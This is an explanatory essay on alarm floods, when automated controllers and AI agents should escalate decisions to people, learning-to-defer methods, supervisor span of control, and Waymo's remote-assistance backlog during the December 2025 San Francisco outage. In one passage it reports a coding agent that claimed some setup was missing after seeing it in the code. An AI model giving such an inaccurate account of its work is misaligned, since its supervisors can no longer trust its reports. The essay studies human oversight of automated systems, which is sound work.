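Engineers take their limits on alarm rates mainly from EEMUA 191, an industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both. An alarm flood begins, by its definition, at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The main limits, which apply to large plants with a central control room, are:

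| Measure | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms per operator in ten minutes, steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | below 1% | above 2.5% |

The first limit assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. The second limit, ten alarms in ten minutes, leaves one minute for each, so an operator can't treat them all with the same care. Some engineers questioned whether it was appropriate. According to *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), Reising, Downs and Bayn then modelled human performance in two ways and found the limit reasonable. However, models are weaker evidence than observations of operators during a real upset.

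Some plants have far exceeded these limits. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people. Operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. That is two to three every ten minutes, already a poor rate if one operator had to handle them all. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, arriving at 12 a minute, about 12 times the threshold for a flood.

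The best-known British case is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a barrage of alarms that lasted for the five hours before the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control room's graphics gave no adequate overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively. The staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down.

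The operators at Milford Haven had a lot of information about individual parts, some of it false. They had to decide whether to keep the plant running, a decision at the top of Rasmussen's hierarchy, where they had very little information. Comparing the flow into the affected equipment with the flow out might have exposed the shut valve, because the comparison wouldn't have depended on the valve's own indicator. Better displays would not have removed the other causes HSE lists, which include poor maintenance and a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed.

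Companies can cut the number of alarms by repairing the few that go off most often, such as those that switch on and off repeatedly because of a worn sensor. They can also rank the rest by priority. The IChemE Safety Centre's targets are roughly 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If half of all alarms were high priority, the label would hardly help an operator choose between them.

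### What an escalation message should contain

HSE recommends that an alarm should alert, inform and guide the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out. A message that asks a person for a decision should meet at least the same standard. The cases above suggest that it should state the decision needed, the evidence, the controller's uncertainty, the deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers. This list is an inference from failures, and a trial could show that some items matter much more than others.

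The person answering has to know what each possible answer will cause. Rasmussen and Goodstein note that messages between designers, computers and operators range from neutral facts to direct orders, and that their form implicitly assigns authority and responsibility. The Austin prompt was phrased as a factual question, but the answer worked as permission to drive. If a car's software needs only a fact, it should still weigh the answer against its own readings, and if it needs permission, the agent should know that.

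The evidence should include something the controller has not interpreted, such as live video or the raw flow readings, so that the supervisor doesn't repeat the controller's mistakes. Readings that count against the controller's conclusion are especially useful. But sending everything would be a mistake, because extra facts worsened the basketball fans' predictions and some language models' ordering decisions.

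The controller's uncertainty affects how much weight an answer deserves. Suppose the car's software gives a 90 per cent probability that the bus's signals are active, and the agent answers wrongly one time in ten. One in ten is also the rate at which HSE's *Control systems* assumes that operators in a well-designed system fail to take the right action. If the two make their errors independently, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

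(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

A "No" from an agent who was wrong only one time in 100, the best rate HSE thinks achievable, would lower the probability from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent, still far too high for driving past. An agent who could see the 90 per cent figure would also have a reason to look again before answering "No". The figure would have to be roughly right, because a controller that reported high confidence when it was wrong would mislead the agent.

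The deadline has to allow for the time before the message arrives and the time needed to act on the answer. Suppose a vessel overflows 30 minutes after its level crosses the alarm limit. The alarm comes five minutes late because it uses a ten-minute average, and the remedy takes 12 minutes to work. The operator then has 13 minutes to decide. If each alarm takes ten minutes to handle, that is enough when the operator is free, but too little when another alarm is already waiting. The message should give the deadline as a clock time, because "within 13 minutes" will be wrong if the operator doesn't read it immediately.

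A default is necessary because people sometimes don't answer in time. Without an answer, the controller has no new information about the bus or the vessel, so it has to act on its own estimate. The threshold for overriding a formula applies here too. If driving past children is 999 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that the bus is still loading is above 0.1 per cent. A car stopped on a railway crossing or a vessel about to overflow needs a different default, because waiting is the more dangerous choice there.

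For the Austin car, a message along these lines could have been short: "Stopped for a probable school bus (90 per cent). Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out? If you confirm neither, the car will drive past. Live video is attached. There is no deadline, and the car will stay stopped until you answer." The screen would also need a "can't tell" button, which should leave the car where it is.

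The person's system also has to distinguish a controller with nothing to report from one that has stopped working. Before the North American blackout of 2003, for instance, a control room's alarm system failed without the operators noticing. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for joint work by people and AI agents, requires an agent's decision to escalate or abstain to be recorded as an explicit event, distinct from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. A plant could meet the same need more simply by having every controller send a short signal at fixed intervals and raising an alarm when one is missing.

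## When should a controller pass a decision to a person?

A controller should escalate when deciding for itself would cost more, on average, than asking. A simple version of this comparison needs five quantities. Let p be the chance that the controller gets the case wrong, h the chance that the person gets the same case wrong, and L the loss from an error. Let c be the cost of the person's time and d the cost of the delay. Deciding alone then costs pL on average, and escalating costs hL + c + d. Escalating is cheaper when

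p > h + (c + d)/L

Suppose an error costs 1,000, a review costs 5, the delay costs 15 and the person is wrong 3 times in 100 (all invented figures). The threshold is 0.03 + (5 + 15)/1,000 = 0.05, so the controller should decide every case in which its own chance of error is below 5 per cent. Asking always costs 20, so it is worthwhile only if the person's chance of error is more than 2 percentage points lower than the controller's.

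If better information cut the person's error rate to 1 in 100, the threshold would fall to 0.03, so a company that improves its supervisors' displays should expect to escalate more cases. If the delay cost 95 instead of 15, the original threshold would rise to 0.13, and the controller should settle many more doubtful cases itself. A controller that is wrong one time in ten should ask a person with the original error rate only if an error costs more than about 286, which is 20 divided by the 0.07 difference in error rates.

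The rule is related to the reject option, which C. K. Chow studied in 1957 for programs that may decline to classify an input. Chow's version assigns a single fixed penalty to declining. The version above uses separate penalties for the person's errors, the person's time and the delay, so a designer can change each one separately.

### Why the threshold fails in practice

The calculation is easy once someone has supplied p and h, but those estimates can be wrong. For example, a controller may report a 2 per cent chance of error on cases it gets wrong 10 per cent of the time. It will then keep those cases at an average cost of 100 each, when escalating them would cost 50 each. Engineers can correct this by comparing the reported figures with a record of past mistakes.

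That correction doesn't help with mistakes the controller lacks the information to detect. For example, the level loop can't distinguish a weak feed from a leak, so it opens the inlet valve for both. Suppose the level falls 1,000 times, 40 of them because of a leak. The correct value of p is 0.04 in every case. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the loop escalates nothing and makes 40 errors, which cost 40,000.

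The rule has not failed here, since escalating all 1,000 cases would cost 50,000. If the loop also had flow readings, it could escalate only the 40 leaks, at a total cost of 2,000. If it had a procedure for leaks as well, it might not need the person at all.

Using the person's overall error rate can also lead to wrong escalations, because the cases a controller finds difficult are often difficult for people too. A supervisor who is wrong 3 times in 100 overall might be wrong 12 times in 100 on blurred pictures and contradictory readings. The threshold for those cases would then be 0.14. A controller that used the overall rate would escalate a case with p = 0.10, at a cost of 140, when deciding alone would have cost 100.

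The value of h also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. The share of healthy patients they cleared fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. For healthy patients, a threshold set in the early morning would have been 11 percentage points too low by late morning.

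### Beer's timed alerts

A controller can avoid estimating p if it escalates any problem it has not fixed within a set time. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, used this idea in Cybersyn, a project to help the Chilean government manage its state-run industries between 1971 and 1973. Factories sent daily figures, such as raw materials used and workers absent, by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. If one level did not fix a problem in time, the alert went to the next, from the firm to the branch of industry, then the sector, and finally the whole economy. Beer called the alerts algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

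A timed alert prevents a factory manager who wrongly believes that everything is under control from holding a problem back indefinitely. However, the problem reaches the top level only after three intervals have passed. That delay may be acceptable for a shortage of raw materials, but not for a vessel that overflows in half an hour. The alert also works only if the problem shows up in the figures.

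Cybersyn provides little evidence of how well its alerts worked. The team had modelled and connected only about twenty factories when a military coup ended the project in September 1973, and the government regularly used only the telex network.

### Learning whom to trust with a case

A program can also learn from past cases whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right. Madras and colleagues introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. A classifier proposes an answer, and a deferral rule determines whether the program uses it or asks the person. If there is no penalty for review or delay, the best deferral rule is to ask whenever the person's chance of being right on that case is at least as high as the classifier's. This is the threshold rule with c and d set to zero.

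Training a program to decide when to ask a person is difficult because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, while the usual training methods need a target that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag treated "ask the person" as one more answer, so a program that sorts pictures into ten categories has eleven options. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct category, and if the person was right, it raises the score of the eleventh option too.

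Suppose that, for some kind of picture, the most likely category is correct 80 per cent of the time and the person is right 90 per cent of the time. With enough data, the program gives that category a share of 0.8/1.9, or about 42 per cent, and gives asking the person a share of 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, so it asks the person. Mozannar and Sontag's training target was the first of this kind with a proof that fully optimising it also minimises the number of mistakes.

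Learned deferral addresses the problem of hard cases directly by estimating the person's accuracy on similar cases. But it can't separate the leaks from the weak feeds if the past records contain only the level. It also needs cases with records of both the person's answer and the correct one, including easy cases that nobody would normally escalate.

Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues' program instead keeps a running record of whether the person was right on recent cases, and defers less when accuracy drops. It consistently outperformed standard learned deferral at classifying pictures, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The people in these tests were simulated, although some simulations followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. In real use, the program can update its record only from cases that it has escalated and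 somebody has later checked. If it stops escalating cases to a tired radiologist, it may be slow to detect that the radiologist's accuracy has recovered.

Escalation can also tire the person answering. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy depends on how much work they have already done. The training procedure samples fatigue patterns at random, and the simulated person makes more errors as fatigue sets in. Under such a model, answering one question can make later answers less accurate, so c should be higher than the price of the minutes spent answering.

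*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a different extension, in which the program chooses both who handles a case and which extra information to buy for them. Information is worth buying when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. In the worked example, a report that cuts the person's error rate from 3 to 1 per cent saves 20 per case, so it is worth any fee below 20. The report can also turn the second-best choice of person into the best one.

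Learning jointly which expert to use and whether to obtain a report takes some care. Suppose expert 1 has a total penalty of 0.10 without a report and 0.90 with one, because the report itself carries a large penalty, while expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the report. Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural method, which multiplies the training targets for the two choices, can give the experts scores of 0.60 and 0.40 and pick expert 2. The method counts the report's penalty against expert 1 even though the best choice doesn't include the report.

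### A budget of alarms

A controller that asks a person for help now may leave them with less attention for a worse problem an hour later. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) turned this problem into a competition with 100 participants.

The participants' AI agents ran a simulated electricity grid through 24 separate weeks, in steps of five minutes. They could switch lines, rearrange connections at substations and change the output of power plants. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If another line then stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically, which could overload others. A week ended in failure as soon as any customers lost power.

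An agent with low confidence in its own actions could send an alarm to a human operator and name one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. The operator had at most three units and regained 1.5 a day. An alarm was valid only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, because the operator would need time to study the problem. An alarm sent at the ideal time, 35 minutes before, scored 100 points, or about 67 if the agent named the wrong area. A blackout without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points, and a week with no blackout earned the full 100.

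A budget like this raises the threshold for asking. If using an alarm now loses 50 worth of later chances, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.05 to 0.10. This loss changes from hour to hour. It is small when the operator's attention is at its maximum, since any further attention regained would be wasted, and large when only one alarm is left.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
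| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with less than one alarm left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner gave slightly more useful warnings with fewer alarms. It searched up to four moves ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of moves that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload. In one week in January it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then had none left. The other six missed warnings, three by each agent, came only about ten minutes before the blackout, often right after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. A better threshold would not have helped much in those cases, because the agents had no way to foresee the problem early enough to give 35 minutes' notice.

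Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. They paired it with two agents and ran each through 24 simulated months, all of which ended in a blackout. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of the 24 months with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with a capable agent that took corrective action. An improved rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

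The rule did worse with the better agent because an overload no longer meant that a blackout was coming. The agent could clear many overloads itself, so alarms about them wasted the operator's attention, and the remaining blackouts had more complicated causes. An alarm rule may therefore need replacing when somebody upgrades the controller, even if the plant stays the same.

The competition used a number that went up and down in place of a human operator, so the results don't show whether 35 minutes is enough, or whether a person who got a valid alarm would have prevented the blackout.

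### Search, continue or ask

A controller that lacks a fact can sometimes look for it instead of asking a person, or do other work in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that take their questions to the same person. For example, each agent might be buying something for the same manager without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search those records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

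Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. Every failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance of success falls to 21 per cent for the second search, then to 14, 8, 4 and 2 per cent for the next four.

Suppose the agent has already asked and has no other work. A search costs 0.1, the manager's answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. A successful search saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of two periods, a total of 3. After four failed searches, another is worth about 0.13, more than it costs. After five, another is worth about 0.07, so the agent should stop searching and wait.

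How soon the agent should send the question depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. With the same figures, the agent should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Like Beer's alerts, this rule triggers escalation after a run of failures, but its limit is calculated from the costs and the chance of success.

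Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be quicker to ask its manager a question than an idle agent. An idle agent loses nothing by checking the records first, but a search would hold up an agent that still has prices to compare. That agent can instead send the question immediately and compare prices while it waits. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one extra unit of work.

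Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves can have a similar effect, because it makes asking early less of a commitment. With the same figures, the manager again answers 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, but the total cost, including the manager's extra time, falls slightly from 3.60 to 3.55. A manager who judged agents only by how seldom they asked would therefore prefer not to allow withdrawal, even though the total cost is higher without it.

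Which question a manager should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with a manager who is always available. Task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not there. With only these two tasks, answering A first gives a slightly better result (6.10 against 6.14, where lower is better). If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, answering B first becomes better (7.36 against 7.65), because the agent working on A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for the third task. No score calculated from each task alone can give the right order in both situations.

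Calculating the best plan for many tasks at once takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate the extra cost of sharing a manager instead of each task having its own. If neither agent can search or do other work, this extra cost is the less urgent task's cost of delay multiplied by the average wait for the manager. They add the extra costs to the costs of the individual tasks to get an estimate that each agent can use in planning.

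In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average only 0.07 per cent above the best possible. It cost 18 to 31 per cent less than simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Most of that saving came from weighing up searching and asking for each task. A policy that did this separately for each task, ignoring the competition for the manager, cost only 1.24 per cent more than the best possible. Coordination across tasks mattered more in larger groups, saving 12.1 per cent with 48 tasks.

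Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out the purchasing tasks, while a script acted as the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the coordinated policy saved an average of 11.2 per cent compared with the uncoordinated one. This is close to the 9.4 per cent their model predicted, but the test included only ten groups of four tasks, and the savings varied widely between groups.

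The model leaves out the choice between asking and risking a mistake, which is much of what makes the threshold rule difficult. The manager's answers are always right and an agent never acts on a guess, so the agent chooses only how to get the answer. The policy also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often the manager is available. When that estimate was 0.2 too low, the cost was at worst about 10 per cent above the lowest possible.

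### Taking control and giving it back

Sometimes the person takes over the whole job for a while instead of answering a single question. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) base the decision to take over on the agent's recent mistakes. They describe a coding agent that tried to open a script in the wrong place after a search had shown where it was, and later reported that a piece of setup was missing after seeing it in the code. If one error makes another more likely, for instance because the agent goes on working from a false belief, a supervisor can learn something about p by counting errors, whatever confidence the agent reports.

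Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones. In 78 coding sessions that contained 52 errors, a model that used the timing of earlier errors predicted errors better than one that did not. The improvement is equivalent to making each error about 21 per cent more likely under the model, which is useful but modest. Using earlier errors also improved predictions in a second set of records, with 9,017 decisions by AI agents. Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work could cause several, and a person who took over would then face the same difficult work.

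In their model, each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.5 to that rate, with the increase halving every hour. An error costs 1,000, and a person who makes no errors can do the job for 200 an hour. Just after an error, the agent's expected losses are 600 an hour, so the person is cheaper. After about 2.3 hours, the agent's rate has fallen to 0.2 and its expected losses to 200 an hour, so the person should hand the job back. Taking over for that long saves about 345, so it is worthwhile only if the two handovers together cost less than that.

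This calculation ignores the further errors that each error can cause. In the example, one error directly causes about 0.72 more, and those can cause others, for a total of about 3.6 errors counting the first. With half the added rate, the total would be about 1.6. With one and a half times the added rate, each error would cause more than one other on average, and errors would multiply until somebody stepped in.

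Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions in a simulation, where the person could also choose how carefully to check the AI's work. The more strongly errors triggered further errors, the more the program put the person in charge. When the AI was in charge at the start, the person was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time at half the standard strength of this effect, 46.4 per cent at the standard strength and 73.6 per cent at 1.5 times the standard strength. The person's share also fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent as the person's fixed cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard level.

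A high penalty for handovers made the program stay with whoever was already in charge. As the penalty rose, the person's share of the time fell if the AI had started the job and rose if the person had. Two supervisors with the same penalties and the same AI could therefore behave quite differently depending on who started the job.

The program scored better overall, on a measure combining progress, costs and risk, than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When the person started, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. A version without the detailed memory of when errors had happened scored −97.2, so switching on poorer information was worse than not switching.

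These results come from a simulation whose designers chose how much checking helps, and in which the supervisor learns of every error promptly. If errors were discovered late, they could accumulate before anybody took over, and Yan and colleagues suggest that steadier supervision might then be worth more. The program sets only how urgently control should be transferred, so the handover comes after a random wait. Yan and colleagues say that a critical error may require an immediate override, which their model doesn't cover.

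## How many controllers can one person supervise?

Escalating a case to a person helps only if that person has time to handle it. A supervisor's span is the number of controllers, vehicles or agents they can serve. It depends on how often each one needs help, how long the help takes, and whether many need it at once.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the operator needs to get it going again, most of which goes on thinking. Then

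fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of instruction takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can run ten such robots (the fan-out). Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the instruction time to 30 seconds.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. If it moved more slowly, its neglect time would be longer, but it would get no more done. A robot given instructions in formal logic might run much longer on its own, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would have less free time than before.

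The formula gives an upper limit. An operator has to remember what each robot was doing, so the interaction effort grows with the number of robots. If running ten of them raises it from one minute to two, the fan-out falls to 11/2, or 5.5. The robots may also run out of useful work or get in each other's way. Experimenters can find the practical limit by adding robots until performance stops improving. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the gains levelled off at about eight robots in a simulated search task, though the number depends heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve.

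The operators in Olsen and Goodrich's work often noticed that a robot was heading into a dead end before the robot detected a problem. An operator who waited for robots to request help could supervise more of them but would miss these cases. A large span of control can therefore be partly the result of not looking for problems.

### Garicano's hierarchy

Economists have studied how many people one manager supervises in a firm. In Garicano's model (*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, 2000), workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and specialists deal with the exceptional ones. Garicano showed that this arrangement is natural when it is costly to match each problem with somebody who can solve it.

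Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and passes a share q of them to a specialist, and each question takes up a fraction t of the specialist's day. Each worker then uses tq of the specialist's time, so

span = 1/(tq)

With t = 0.1 and q = 0.2, one specialist can serve 50 workers. The fan-out calculation gives the same answer. Each worker asks a question every five days on average, and each question takes a tenth of a day of the specialist's time, so the specialist can serve 5/0.1 = 50 workers.

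Training the workers to solve more problems raises the span, but perhaps by less than a manager expects. If q falls to 0.1, the span doubles to 100, provided the remaining questions take no longer than before. However, the workers will probably have learned to solve the easier questions, leaving the specialist with the harder ones. If these take a fifth of a day on average, the span falls back to 50.

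*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this kind of hierarchy. Such models usually assume that whoever knows more can solve every problem the other can (*The Turing Valley*, 2024). Under that assumption, an AI that knows less than people belongs at the lower level, where it handles routine problems and passes the rest up to human specialists, whose time limits how many copies of it a firm can use. An AI that knows more than people belongs at the upper level and answers their questions, so the number of people it can supervise depends on computing power.

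*The Turing Valley* drops this assumption and lets people and machines know different things, so neither ranks above the other. Together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. Human time is still the bottleneck in that model, because computing power is plentiful by comparison.

### When everyone asks at once

The span formulas use averages, so they give the number of people a fleet needs over a long period but not how long anyone waits. Suppose 3,000 driverless cars each send a request every two hours, each request takes two minutes to answer, and 70 people are on duty. (These figures are invented, but the fleet and staff sizes resemble Waymo's.) One person can serve 120/2 = 60 cars, so the fleet needs 50 people. The 70 on duty are busy 71 per cent of the time.

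This works well as long as the cars' requests are independent. Under the standard call-centre formula, Erlang C, about one request in 200 would wait, for six seconds on average. Waits are this rare and short in large part because the staff share the work. If each person instead handled a separate group of 43 cars, they would be almost as busy, but about two requests in three would wait, for more than five minutes on average.

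Suppose the rate of requests triples, from 1,500 to 4,500 an hour. Seventy people can answer 2,100 an hour, so at first the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour. If cars stop until they get an answer, they send no more requests while they wait, so the backlog eventually levels off. At that point, the 1,400 cars still moving send 2,100 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer working at full speed. The other 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, are stopped and wait about 46 minutes each.

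The staff can expect about 50 requests in any two minutes, with a standard deviation of about 7, so independent requests would practically never jump to 150. Such a surge needs a common cause, such as a power cut or a flood, that gives many cars the same difficulty. Arrow and Radner's result that fluctuations cancel out in a large team doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the fluctuations are independent. For n cars whose requests have a correlation of r, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. With 3,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes it about 31 times as large.

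Average demand is a poor guide to how many people a company needs during a surge. Six hours of tripled demand would raise the year's average by about 0.1 per cent, so a company that staffed for the average would see no reason to hire more people. Covering the surge would take 150 people, 100 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) illustrates the gap on a national scale. If each vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and each request takes five minutes, one fully occupied operator could serve over 4,700 vehicles. The paper estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support a national fleet. But if an emergency left 147,000 vehicles needing help at the same time, the last ones would wait more than half an hour for an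 operator, even with every operator on duty.

A larger support centre doesn't necessarily smooth out surges. When callers are independent, swings in demand become smaller relative to the staff as the centre grows. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a centre in which one car's request creates a large batch of tasks. Software simulates many situations the car might meet next and sends them to different people, so that the answers are ready in advance. If the batches grow along with the staff, the swings stay just as large relative to the staff, and the queue grows in sudden jumps and shrinks gradually. The paper mentions disasters as another source of large batches. Remote support was still much more efficient in this analysis than a safety driver in every car.

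### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

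*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city, so some cars probably stopped more than once.

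People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The surge therefore delayed the callers who could best say which car was blocking an ambulance.

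Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it said they had worked in smaller outages. The threshold rule for escalation helps explain why they stopped working. A car's decision to request confirmation accounts for its own delay, but in a backlog the request also delays every car behind it. With 70 people answering and two minutes per request, one extra request adds about 1.7 seconds to each later wait. If 1,000 cars are waiting behind it, they lose nearly half an hour in total. A confirmation that is worth requesting on a quiet day may not be worth requesting in an outage, even if the car's uncertainty is the same.

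Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Without it, a car at a dark junction has only its own readings, which may not show whether one signal has failed or the whole district has lost power. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the city's hearing in March 2026 that the cars no longer needed to contact remote assistance about dark signals during a regional outage.

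The remedy gave the cars system-wide information and left the decision with them, instead of referring more decisions to people. In the invented example, a message that prevented the 3,000 extra requests an hour would do as much as hiring 80 more people and, unlike hiring, would take effect everywhere at once.

The approach works only for causes the company has recognised and can describe to the cars. A false message could also mislead the whole fleet at once, whereas one agent's wrong answer, like the one in Austin, usually affects far fewer cars. Waymo did not estimate how many requests the outage information would have prevented in December.

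Withdrawing cars early is another way to reduce requests. Koopman told Fortune that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo paused the service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. In the invented example, 1,600 cars end up stationary if nobody intervenes. Stopping 1,600 cars at the start would leave the same number running, but the company could choose where the cars stopped, and the other 1,400 would get prompt answers.

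### Cars that block each other

Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered several possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed, or the cars, which can reject advice, might have rejected everything the remote agents suggested. Smith also suspected that companies across the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Delays can then grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, though it doesn't show how well the company sorted its requests.

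Smith noticed in the pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

Suppose five robotaxis stand in a line and only the one in front has room to move. If the four behind it asked for help first and human agents answer in order of arrival, the first four answers free no cars and take eight minutes of the agents' time. Those four cars may also have to ask again. The right order depends on the cars' relative positions, which no single request contains. An agent who could see all five cars on a map would at least know which one to help first. Wang, Liu and Wang found a similar problem with AI agents that share a manager, where the best question to answer first depended on the others waiting.

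Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system. It declined to say when it would have enough capacity to improve its response times.

### How many people Waymo has

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. At the San Francisco hearing two weeks later, Waymo's representatives declined to give a ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

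The ratio of 43 doesn't measure span, because it doesn't show how busy the agents are. Estimating their workload would require the number of requests and the time each one takes. The seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey then asked the national road safety regulator to investigate, and was preparing legislation on remote assistance.

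Waymo's own figures set a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents can't have spent more than about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The true figure could be far lower, because the 1.8 minutes includes time spent waiting for requests. The average also doesn't show the agents' workload in the busiest hour of the year.

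The fleet had since grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty to keep the February ratio, and with 70 it would have about 64 vehicles per agent. The company may have hired more people or reduced requests per car, but outsiders can't tell which without newer figures.

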